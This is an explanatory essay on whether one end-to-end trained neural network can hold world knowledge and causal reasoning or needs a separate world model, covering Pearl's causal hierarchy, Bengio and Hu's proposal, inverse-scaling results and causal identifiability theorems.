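# Can one end-to-end trained network represent world knowledge and causal reasoning, or does it need a separate world model?

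## What it means for a network to hold a model of the world

A world model is anything in an AI system that describes its surroundings or how they change. The idea is older than the field. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting (*'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a hand-written model to answer questions about blocks on a table. Such models did not work in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them.

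Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, reopened this debate because they answer questions about the world even though nobody writes a model of the world into them. Some researchers think a network must have formed a world model to do this. Others suspect that it has learned a large collection of disconnected rules of thumb. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu argued in 2023 that one component should hold knowledge of the world and another should answer questions.

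### Training a language model

A neural network is a large arithmetic function that passes numbers through layers of simple, connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "Following the storm, the road was", a good model gives "wet" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none.

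Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network works through billions or trillions of examples. At each position an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that really came next, then nudges the weights so that this token would have been a little more likely. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

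The bar means "given". This identity holds for any sequence, so the objective doesn't limit the subject matter. A network can better predict the next token in chemistry papers, court reports and chess games if it has learned some chemistry, law and chess. Nobody specifies which features the network should learn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, optimization produces the features at every layer.

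Pre-training produces a network that continues text. Developers then train it to answer questions and complete tasks, partly on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The network generates these steps one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

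Training of this kind is end-to-end, meaning that one process adjusts the weights together to improve the final output, and no part is trained or specified separately. The stages differ in their data and scoring, but the same network passes through all of them. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the scores, but they do not assign any group of weights to store the fact that Paris is the capital of France or to draw conclusions from it.

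A commercial AI product often includes more than a single network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The question of what one network can do is about the model, because a product can look up a map that its network has not learned.

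### The state of things and what follows from an action

The term "world model" has different meanings in different fields. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that in reinforcement learning it refers to a learned rule for simulating possible futures before acting; in computer vision, it often refers to a generator of video or three-dimensional scenes. A generator's output can look right even if the generator represents very little about the world. World Labs, a company that builds such systems, concedes in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) that a video model may generate a city that looks flawless from above but becomes incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

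Tic-tac-toe can illustrate two of the meanings. A game can be written as a list of moves, with the squares numbered from 1 to 9, row by row. The list "5, 1, 9" puts an X in the centre, an O in the top left corner and an X in the bottom right. A network trained only on such lists to predict the next move may have a representation of the state, meaning that a pattern in its activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) corresponds to the current board.

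Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this sense of the term precisely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. A person can reduce the real living room directly to a simple floor plan with the robot marked on it. Alternatively, the first part of the network can process a camera image of the room, and a simple function can read the plan off the resulting activations. If both routes give the same plan, the network contains a world model. In symbols, φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where α is the observation, f₁ the first part of the network, g the simple readout and φ the direct simplification.

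The readout must be simple because a complicated one could work out the property itself from the network's activations, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. Researchers therefore use a probe, a small and usually linear model trained to predict the property from the activations. Under a further test from Li and colleagues, the network has not learned the property in any interesting sense if an equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Tic-tac-toe fails this test because X makes the odd-numbered moves and O the even ones, so a tally over the list of moves gives the board. In Othello, a move turns over pieces already on the board, so a tally no longer works, which makes Othello a better subject for experiments.

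Playing a game well does not prove that a system represents the game's state. A program that stored every possible list of tic-tac-toe moves, along with the board that comes next, would never make a mistake, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They define a world model by what happens inside a system, while other researchers define it by behaviour, which accounts for some of the disagreement over the evidence.

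A transition rule gives the next board, given the current board and a move. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) writes it as s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a), meaning that the next state s′ follows with some probability from the present state s and an action a. With such a rule, a program can do what Craik had in mind and try O in square 3, then each reply by X, before it chooses a move. A network could represent the present board without having this rule, and might then go directly from the board to a habitual move.

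The transition rule also differs from a policy, which in reinforcement learning is whatever selects the action. Someone can know exactly how chess pieces move and still play terribly. Yet a single network can learn both the rule and a policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, imagines a record in which observations and actions alternate, such as board, move, board, move. A network that predicts the next item acts as a policy when a move is due and as a transition rule when a board is due, with the same training objective throughout. Zhu warns, however, that a network can predict plausible sequences without having learned accurately what actions do, and that ordinary pre-training on text does not guarantee accurate predictions for unfamiliar actions or long chains of actions.

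### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

A causal model, the strongest of the three senses, describes which variables directly affect which others, and how. In tic-tac-toe it hardly differs from the transition rule, because the board and the move fully determine the next board. In most real situations, the current state and an action don't determine the outcome so completely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about the world into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match with seeing, doing and imagining.

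Suppose a road is wet in the morning if it has rained or the town's water cart has passed. Rain falls on 20% of mornings and the cart comes on 10%, independently of the rain. This is a small causal model of the kind that Bareinboim and colleagues define. It has background quantities with probabilities (rain and cart) and a function that determines each remaining variable from its causes (wet if rain or cart).

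The lowest level is observation, such as inferring from a wet road whether it rained. The road stays dry on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of mornings and is wet on the other 28%. It rains on 20% of mornings, so seeing a wet road raises the probability of rain from 20% to 20/28, or about 71%.

Now suppose someone hoses the road. Pearl writes this intervention as do(road = wet), to distinguish it from observing that the road is wet. In the model, the intervention replaces the function "wet if rain or cart" with "wet" and changes nothing else. The probability of rain stays at its usual 20%, because wetting the road does not make it rain. A system that holds only the correlation cannot distinguish the intervention from the observation, because a table of how often rain and wet roads occur together fits "rain wets roads" and "wet roads bring rain" equally well.

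Counterfactuals, the level of imagining otherwise, concern a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the road was wet this morning, and we want to know whether it would have been wet if the cart had stayed in the depot. We keep the 71% probability that it had rained, given that the road was wet, then remove the cart and run the model again, which gives an answer of 71%. Predicting whether the road will be wet tomorrow if the cart stays in requires a different calculation. The answer is 20%, because nothing is yet known about tomorrow's weather.

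Bareinboim and colleagues proved that information from a lower level almost never settles questions at a higher one, and any claim about learning causes from data has to account for this. Their result also explains why a transition rule may fall short of a causal model. Suppose the dispatcher starts to send the cart out only under a clear sky. The records will now show that a dry evening nearly always follows a day with the cart out. A network trained on the cart's movements will learn this pattern and predict well as long as the dispatcher keeps to the habit. But sending the cart out under black clouds will not make the evening dry.

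Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give three conditions for a prediction conditioned on an action to count as a prediction of the action's effect. Either the actions in the data were random, or the state that the model uses must include every common cause of action and outcome (here, the sky). The recorded action must be the same as the action now under consideration. The data must also contain each action in each kind of situation. The dispatcher's records also fail this last condition because they contain no example of the cart under cloud, so giving the network the sky as an input would not be enough. Without these conditions, they write, the rule is "only a predictive conditional".

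Authors do not always keep to this. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates state from dynamics clearly enough, but describes a model of the form "next state = f(state, action)" as capturing causal regularities. A model can have this form without capturing them.

Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a comparison by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that distinguishes several senses of "world model". Andreas ranks a lookup table, which holds a fixed list of answers, lowest. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later in their orbits. Showing how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

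### Implicit, explicit and separate models

A world model is implicit when researchers can recover it from a network's activations or behaviour though nobody built it in. It is explicit when designers deliberately included it and know where it is. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the system exposes a standalone dynamics function that it can run forward to predict what comes next. A separate world model is a distinct component, or a distinct object produced by a learning process, that people or programs can query and check independently of the component that gives the answers. An explicit model need not be separate, since a single network can have an extra output that predicts the next observation while sharing most of its weights with the output that selects actions.

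A separate world model need not be hand-written or symbolic. The typical design that Oh describes has four learned functions, all of which can be neural networks: one compresses each observation, another carries the history forward, a third predicts the next compressed state, and a fourth turns this state back into an observation. A language model can also serve as a separate world model. Zhu lists several systems in which one simulates websites, so that an agent can check the predicted result of a click before clicking.

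A component that its designers call a world model may still be a poor one. In Zhu's extreme example, a network that compresses every observation to the same constant can predict its own next state perfectly but is useless for any decision. A separate neural network may also be as hard to interpret as the large network whose work it was meant to reduce. A causal diagram or a short program is easier to inspect, but a person or a learning process has to find the right one.

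### Four questions in one

The question of whether a single end-to-end trained network is enough contains four separate questions, which people often argue about as if they were one.

A mathematical construction or one convincing example is enough to show that an end-to-end trained network can represent knowledge of states, transitions or causes. Theorems can also show that certain data do not determine the causes, whatever learner is used.

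Possibility proofs can't show whether ordinary training produces these representations. To find out, researchers have to examine networks trained that way. These are either small networks that learned a game or a map whose true structure the experimenter knows, or large language models that researchers search for structure with probes.

It also matters whether the network uses what it represents, and whether it does so reliably. A probe may find an accurate representation of the board that plays no part in choosing the next move. Mitchell makes the related point that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and the mechanism that does the reading inside a network is poorly understood. Stronger evidence comes from activation interventions, in which an experimenter changes the internal representation of the board and checks whether the predicted moves change to match. Tests under altered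 conditions and the record of deployed systems also provide evidence. Behaviour can mislead, however, because a correct answer to a familiar problem may come from something like the lookup table, and a wrong answer may come from a network that has the knowledge but fails to apply it.

To find out whether a separate world model would do better than a single network, we need to compare them fairly. If designers give the separate system the correct causal diagram while the single network has to learn everything from raw text, any better performance by the separate system may be due more to the diagram than to the separation.

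## The argument that one network should not both store knowledge and answer questions

In their 2023 blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu doubt that more scale alone will stop large language models from making factual errors and behaving unpredictably. They attribute these problems to using one network both to store knowledge and to answer questions, two jobs with different requirements. They still think scaling works very well, and they warn against building knowledge into a system by hand if that makes it harder to scale.

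They define reasoning as asking and answering questions from a source of knowledge. The answering part, which they call inference, is a search for the most probable solutions under

P(solution | query, knowledge)

In the wet-road example, the knowledge is the small causal model with its two probabilities, the query is whether it rained given that the road is wet, and the solution is "probably yes". A solution may also include an explanation that links the query to the answer. The formula does not require separate components to hold the knowledge and compute the probability. The argument for separating them depends on how large each should be.

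### Compact knowledge, large-scale inference

Bengio and Hu argue from Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, that a world model should use as few bits as it can and reuse the same pieces of knowledge in many situations. In their example, someone who works out the few rules of the board game Go from records of games can account for games that nobody has played yet. The amount of data also limits how large a world model can usefully be. If training makes full use of a bigger network's parameters, the network easily overfits, meaning that it learns accidents of its examples that do not hold elsewhere.

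According to this argument, inference needs a large network because exact answers are usually out of reach. An exact method has to consider every combination of possible values for the facts that a question leaves open. Ten unknown yes/no facts give 1,024 combinations, and fifty give more than a quadrillion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an example about the weather. It is easy to state how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but working out how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet means considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause.

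A network can avoid most of this work by learning in advance to approximate the answers, which is called amortized inference. The long training run happens once, and each answer afterwards takes little computation. Bengio and Hu compare this to a scientist who practises for two decades and then solves hard problems quickly. The approximation improves as the network grows. They again use Go as an example, because its rules are few and simple but playing at champion level takes a very large network.

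A language model trained end-to-end has to store knowledge and answer questions with the same weights. Bengio and Hu think such a network "might have a hard time" doing both, and that a powerful inference machine that holds its own knowledge can easily end up with an overcomplicated implicit world model. Their post offers no experiment comparing a merged system with a separated one. They propose keeping the world model small and training a large inference network on questions put to that model. Only computing power limits the number of such questions, so the large network should not overfit.

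### The claim that separation needs less data

The 2025 paper, which proposes a system called Scientist AI, develops this into an argument about data. It calls every end-to-end method "model-free" because the network learns to predict without forming explicit hypotheses about what produced the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. Real data is then needed only to identify the right description, which the system can use to generate the rest of its training material.

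They give several examples. The rules of Go fit on one page of code. The equations of physics are short, but using them to predict a molecule's properties takes a compute-intensive simulation or a large network. Wikipedia is tiny compared with the text used to train language models, and people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less text.

Go is the best of these examples because it has a concrete result. A program that learns from expert games can only learn to play like the best humans, whereas AlphaGo became superhuman with the help of games it generated from the rules. But its programmers already knew the rules, so the program didn't have to discover them. The paper concedes that methods with a world model do best when someone supplies the model, as in virtual games, and have generally done less well when the system must learn it. It also says only that the pattern of knowledge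 being short to describe while answers take a lot of computation "seems generally true and probably has an explanation".

Imitation and self-play also differ in their training data, but a single network can be trained on generated data too. Language models already get some from reinforcement learning with automatic checks, although most of what they know still comes from pre-training, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes. In mathematics and programming, the checker does part of what Bengio and Hu want from a world model, since it rejects answers inconsistent with the facts. Most subjects have no such checker. A learned world model would be most useful in those subjects, but also hardest to get right.

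The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker. An encyclopaedia leaves out most of what its readers already know, including how to read it.

### A chain of ten yes/no variables

A small example shows how much a description and its answers can differ in size. Suppose ten yes/no variables form a causal chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before. The first might be whether it rained in the hills, the second whether the stream rose, and the tenth whether a cellar flooded. The causal model needs one number for the first variable, the probability of "yes". For each of the other nine it needs two, the probability of "yes" if the previous variable is "yes" and the probability of "yes" if it is "no". That makes 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 parameters.

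A system that stores answers instead needs a table giving the probability of each of the ten variables for every possible set of evidence about the other nine. Each of those nine may be known to be "yes", known to be "no", or unknown, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 sets of evidence per variable and 10 × 3⁹ = 196,830 entries in total. A learner that filled in every entry separately from experience would need far more data than one that estimated 19 parameters. This is a small example of the 2025 paper's argument.

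The table is a very wasteful way to answer, though. Suppose each variable copies the one before it with probability 0.9. If the first and third are both "yes", the probability that the second is "yes" is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988

Nothing we learn about variables 4 to 10 can change this, so 3⁷ = 2,187 entries in the table hold the same number. The answer to any question depends only on the nearest known variable on each side, which leaves at most 670 different cases. A program can compute the answer without storing even those cases. It works along the chain from both ends, updates a pair of numbers at each link, and combines the results at the variable in question. This requires the 19 parameters and one short rule, applied repeatedly.

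A neural network could learn the same rule. Its weights would hold a compact model, which the network would use to answer all 196,830 questions. We can therefore infer little from the size of the table about how large the network must be or how complicated its knowledge will become.

The chain is an easy case. When many variables affect one another, no shortcut of this kind works in general, and Bengio and Hu are right that good answers then require a lot of computation or a good approximation. But it doesn't follow that knowledge becomes bloated when it shares weights with the machinery that uses it, because that depends on what training does with the spare capacity.

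### What training does with spare capacity

A network with many weights does not have to compute a complicated function. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on functions that take seven yes/no inputs and return one yes/no output. The networks saw the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 possible inputs and had to predict the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 known outputs, and a learner that picks one of these functions at random predicts the rest no better than chance. The networks did far better than chance when the true function was simple.

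The researchers tested whether a preference for simple functions was responsible by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which weakens this preference in the type of network they used. The networks then tended to learn functions more complex than the target, and they made more mistakes on simple targets. Both versions did poorly on very complex targets.

Bengio and Hu partly allow for this. They say that a large network overfits if its parameters are "fully exploited", and ordinary training seems not to exploit them fully. But the networks studied were tiny classifiers, and a preference for simple input-output functions is not quite the same as a preference for compact models of the world. A language model has to learn the function that answers questions, which is complicated by Bengio and Hu's own account.

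A more relevant experiment found some of the overfitting they feared. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes from scratch on simple facts that link two entities. They then tested the models on facts that were missing from the training data but followed from it, as "A is C's grandfather" follows from two facts about fathers. One set of facts, from a real knowledge base, held 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities. Larger models always fitted the training facts better. But when training went on long enough, the error on unseen facts fell as model size increased and then rose again.

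Larger models could match the best result if the researchers used versions from earlier in training, so size alone did not prevent good generalization. The pattern was clearest when random numbers replaced the names of entities and relations, and noisier in ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model of the ideal size can reason over at most about 0.008 bits of information per parameter, far less than such models can memorize. This supports Bengio and Hu's view that drawing conclusions takes much more capacity than storing facts.

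The word "overcomplicated" may also be misleading, because a network can have a lot to learn even when the rules are simple. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games. Its rules and learning method are simple to describe, yet the trained network is large, and they think it would be clearly wrong to say that it had learned almost nothing. They make the same point with Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule updates a grid of cells and shapes called gliders travel across it. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, but one with limited power does better to learn what kinds of objects appear and how they behave, even though none of these objects are in the rule.

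A larger model of the world can be better for a system with limited computing power. It is also hard to separate knowledge from inference. In Conway's Game of Life, "gliders move diagonally" is a useful fact, but it is also a conclusion that someone worked out from the game's rules and stored.

### Answering in several steps

The case for a very large inference machine is strongest when the network has to answer at once. A network that writes a chain of thought can instead take the ten-variable problem one link at a time, reusing the same weights at every step. Bengio and colleagues themselves compare chain of thought with the search that AlphaGo runs before a move, since both use extra computation to refine a quick answer. Chain of thought also resembles Bengio and Hu's description of human reasoning, in which a small number of thoughts each combine very few pieces of knowledge.

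Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models records of students' study hours, sleep, stress and other habits, and asked them to predict the students' grades. As the models reasoned for longer, they tended to give too much weight to sleep and stress and too little to study hours. For a student whose real grade was 7.3, Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning and 5 after long reasoning. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected the problem.

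In another test, the models had to count two items while ignoring irrelevant details. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In one case it answered that someone with a board game and a video game had 26 games, because the question also mentioned a 13% probability. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop on standard school arithmetic.

In the grades example, the quick answer reflected a more accurate picture of the world, and the reasoning departed from it. Bengio and Hu want training to remove this kind of inconsistency, and a separate world model would at least provide something fixed to check the reasoning against. Even so, chain of thought weakens the claim that a single network must do all its inference in one pass.

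Bengio and Hu do not rule out solutions inside one network. They say the world model need not be explicit and could be a neural network that scores how well a solution fits a query. They end with the human brain, where slow thinking might organize fast networks around an "implicitly represented but compact and modular world model". For the near term, they suggest encouraging language models to form world models that are modular and that represent uncertainty and causes. For the long term, they recommend separate components trained jointly, using methods such as their laboratory's generative flow networks. Finding a compact world model inside an ordinary language model would count against their diagnosis, but it would also provide much of what they are asking for.

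### When larger models did worse

Bengio and Hu's main evidence against relying on scale is the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They took the results as a warning against expecting larger models to be more reliable, and noted that many of the tasks involve reasoning. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the contest drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. They tested models spanning five orders of magnitude in training computation.

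In one winning task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit. In every series of models tested, the largest was more likely than the smallest to answer 3 instead of 4. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. This task bears on whether one network should both store knowledge and answer questions, because a system with a separate store of knowledge could, in principle, replace the definition of π and leave everything else unchanged.

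Other tasks are less relevant. In one, the model reads that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must say whether it follows that John has no pet. Small models scored close to 100% and large ones close to 0%, but the correct answer was "Yes" in every example, so a small model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score without using any logic. The organizers attributed the failures to reliance on memorized text, imitation of human mistakes, easier tasks that resembled the real one, and misleading examples in the prompt. None of their tests compared merged systems with separated ones.

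Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found that several of the trends reversed in Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suspect that medium-sized models become good enough to do an easier task that resembles the real one, and that only larger models learn to ignore it. When the prompt included one worked example, the four remaining declines became flat or U-shaped. When the models also wrote out a chain of thought, those of every size answered the question about John's pet almost perfectly.

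Scores that recovered in this way were not always good. On several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest, and on questions with an added "not" the best result was close to chance. Later models did much better on some of the tasks. Gema and colleagues gave nine of the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and all three scored above 98% on the question about John's pet, however long they reasoned.

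Researchers still find some cases of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports it in all four families of image-and-text models it examined, in roughly 3% to 9% of comparisons, although in most cases accuracy fluctuated with size rather than falling steadily. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5%. That gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers picked out the problems on which small models did better.

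These results show that a larger model is not better at everything. They only weakly support separating knowledge from inference, because more scale, a worked example or a few lines of reasoning removed many of the failures without changing the architecture.

### Marcus and Tenenbaum on structured models

Earlier, and on different grounds, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued more strongly that AI needs detailed internal models of the world. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he asked GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join. GPT-2 answered seventeen. Marcus predicted that systems without structured models to reason over would "forever resemble GPT-2", right about some things but never dependable.

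If that prediction meant that networks trained on text would stay at GPT-2's level, it has turned out to be wrong. The publication *Transformer* describes current language models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. The worry about dependability has more support. In a *Daedalus* essay, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum points out that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students in December 2025, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

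Marcus and Bengio disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants a hybrid that combines deep learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning in the tradition of classical AI, and doubts that success at Go carries over to open-ended problems. He was sympathetic to Bengio's earlier work on learning causes and modular structure, but thought that "stronger medicine may be needed". Bengio and Hu are wary of such a hybrid. They want learning to produce the world model and are content for neural networks to represent it.

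In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) points out that mice build models of their surroundings with small brains and no language. Tenenbaum therefore thinks that world modelling comes first and that language later extends it. He accepts language models as models of language use, but not "as end-to-end models of intelligence". He also rejects the idea of one enormous world model, and hypothesizes that the mind builds a small model for each question, containing only the variables that matter, and can discard it afterwards.

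A prototype applies this to questions about team sports, such as how strong Sam is, given who won which races. A language model turns the question into code, generates relevant considerations (stronger athletes may also try harder), and writes a short program that describes, using probabilities, how the variables affect one another. A standard inference method computes the answer from the program. If someone adds that Kay barely slept, the system extends the program to include tiredness.

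Tenenbaum's prototype divides the work differently from Bengio and Hu's proposal. Bengio and Hu would keep knowledge in a compact world model and train a very large network to answer questions from it. In the prototype, the large network's weights hold the background knowledge, and a small program written for the question produces the answer. Because the program is small, inference is efficient, and there is less need for a huge network that has learned the answers in advance.

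The prototype matched people's judgements more closely than a language model alone did, particularly when the question introduced something new. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary, and judgements that match people's can still be wrong. Wherever models of this kind predict human reasoning very well, researchers have written at least part of the code by hand.

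## What has been proved about causal knowledge in trained systems

The best-known theorem about learning causes from data is that observations alone almost never determine what would happen if someone intervened. It applies to every learner, whether a single network or a system with a separate world model. Later theorems show that if an agent already succeeds at a wide range of tasks, its behaviour contains a model of causes, or at least of what its own actions do.

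### Two worlds with the same records

The negative result is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved for Pearl's levels of observing, intervening and imagining what would have happened otherwise. One of their examples shows that observations may not be enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose a hospital records which patients took a treatment and which recovered. Two hidden factors also matter, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

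In world A, patients take the treatment if their first coin is 1 and recover if their second coin is 1, so the treatment makes no difference. In world B, patients take the treatment if their two coins match. Patients whose first coin is 1 recover with or without the treatment. It helps only those whose first coin is 0 and second coin is 1.

| Coins | World A: what the records show | World A: if everyone is treated | World B: what the records show | World B: if everyone is treated |
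|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | untreated, stays ill | stays ill | treated, stays ill | stays ill |
| 0, 1 | untreated, recovers | recovers | untreated, stays ill | recovers |
| 1, 0 | treated, stays ill | stays ill | untreated, recovers | recovers |
| 1, 1 | treated, recovers | recovers | treated, recovers | recovers |

The records look the same in both worlds. A quarter of the patients are treated and recover, a quarter are treated and stay ill, and the untreated patients divide in the same way. Yet if the hospital treated everyone, half the patients would recover in world A and three quarters in world B. The patients the treatment would help in world B have coins that don't match, so they never take it and the records don't show the benefit. Collecting more records would not help, because a learner that receives the same data in both worlds will give the same answer in both, and that answer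 must be wrong in at least one.

The theorem generalizes the example. For a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that one level of the hierarchy determines every answer at the next is zero. Between observation and intervention, this holds without exception, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves. When the variables in a model depend on one another, one can always build a second model in which a single hidden common cause produces the same pattern and none of the variables affects any other.

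Similarly, experimental results don't always determine the answers to counterfactual questions. In a third world, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, who would have lived without it. A perfect randomized trial would find no average effect, just as in world A. But a treated patient who died would have died without the treatment in world A, and would have survived without it in the third world.

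Mistaking an observation for the effect of an intervention can even reverse the advice on whether to intervene. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, doctors give a drug to the patients who would benefit from it, and the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take the drug than among those who don't. But giving the drug to everyone would lower survival by 15 points compared with giving it to no one.

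Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under their theorem, which shows that data from a lower level need to be combined with assumptions. The hospital's records would be enough if it knew that nothing hidden affected both treatment and recovery, which random assignment of the treatment would guarantee. Another common assumption is that real influences do not cancel out exactly. World B violates it, because the treatment affects recovery but the two look unrelated. With this assumption, researchers can often recover parts of a causal diagram from observations alone.

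### Why a larger network does not help

A large enough neural network can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such a network could therefore learn any causal model from enough data. The paper defines a neural causal model, in which a separate small network computes each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. It proves that for any causal model with no loops and finitely many values for each variable, some neural causal model gives exactly the same answers at all three levels (observation, intervention and counterfactuals).

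A network can therefore represent the right causes. But many other neural causal models fit the same observations equally well and disagree about interventions, and training on observations does not favor the right one. Xia and colleagues proved that the hierarchy theorem holds for neural causal models too.

Their remedy is to supply a causal diagram and consider only networks consistent with it. They developed an algorithm that checks whether the diagram and the data together determine the effect of an intervention and, if so, estimates it. This depends on the causal knowledge in the diagram. Splitting a system into a world model and an inference machine adds no such knowledge, so a separate world model trained on the hospital's records could not distinguish world A from world B either.

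A preference for compact models does not solve the problem either. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal models in which a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, however many variables there are. Answering the interventional questions takes information that even unlimited observations do not supply, and the number of bits needed grows with the square of the number of variables.

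This complicates Bengio and Hu's appeal to Occam's razor. If a learner has only observations from such a family and looks for the shortest description that fits them, it will choose one that leaves out the causes. The family is a worst case, and causes may be easier to learn from most data. Still, preferring short descriptions helps a learner find causes only if the data contain evidence about them.

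### Text that reports experiments

Unlike the hospital's records, the text that language models learn from includes experimental results and causal claims, such as that a drug failed its trial or that smoking causes cancer. Text can therefore contain information from the higher levels of the hierarchy, even though the model only observes the text.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. Their example is the effect of altitude on temperature. Someone could learn about it by collecting pairs of measurements from cities and mountain ranges and using an algorithm that infers the direction of the effect under certain assumptions, or by reading in an encyclopaedia that temperature falls with altitude.

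To describe the second route, they define a "meta" causal model, whose variables are themselves facts about causes. In an ordinary causal model, the variables might be a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which one study found to be strongly correlated (r = 0.791), plausibly because both depend on national wealth. A variable in the meta model might be whether chocolate causes Nobel prizes. Text about the study is correlated with the answer, and a network can learn this correlation as it learns any other.

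Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this is what happens whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly. If so, they argue, such models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal knowledge without having it. This would also explain why the answers are sometimes wrong, since plenty of text makes false claims about causes. In their tests, the language models of the time were weak even at parroting.

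The argument by Zečević and colleagues depends on what counts as having causal knowledge. They define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, and say explicitly that the source of the answer doesn't matter. By that definition, a model that has read about altitude and temperature is causal with respect to them. Their conclusion that language models "cannot be causal" relies on a stricter idea, that learning from measurements amounts to understanding but reading an article does not. Most people's knowledge of why smoking is dangerous would also fail that test.

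It is more useful to distinguish repeating a causal fact from working out a new one. Text contains methods as well as facts. For example, textbooks explain why random assignment works and how to compute the effect of an intervention from a causal diagram. A network that learned such a method could apply it to variables that were absent from its training data, which it could not do by repeating facts. The hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because it limits what data determine, not how well a system can reason from a causal model it is given. Small networks trained only on records of other agents' experiments have learned to experiment for themselves, and researchers can use unfamiliar variables to test large models for the same ability.

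### Causal inference with ordinary probability

Bruno Mlodozeniec, David Krueger and Richard Turner argue in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) that ordinary probabilistic modelling can answer any causal question, without Pearl's do-notation or other specifically causal tools. If they are right, a system doesn't need special machinery for causes in addition to whatever it uses to predict, even if causes go beyond correlations.

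In the wet road example, we can add a variable for whether someone hosed the road. Suppose the choice to hose does not depend on the weather and a hosed road is always wet. Then ordinary conditioning on the road being wet and hosed gives a 20% probability of rain, which is the same answer that Pearl's method gives for do(road = wet).

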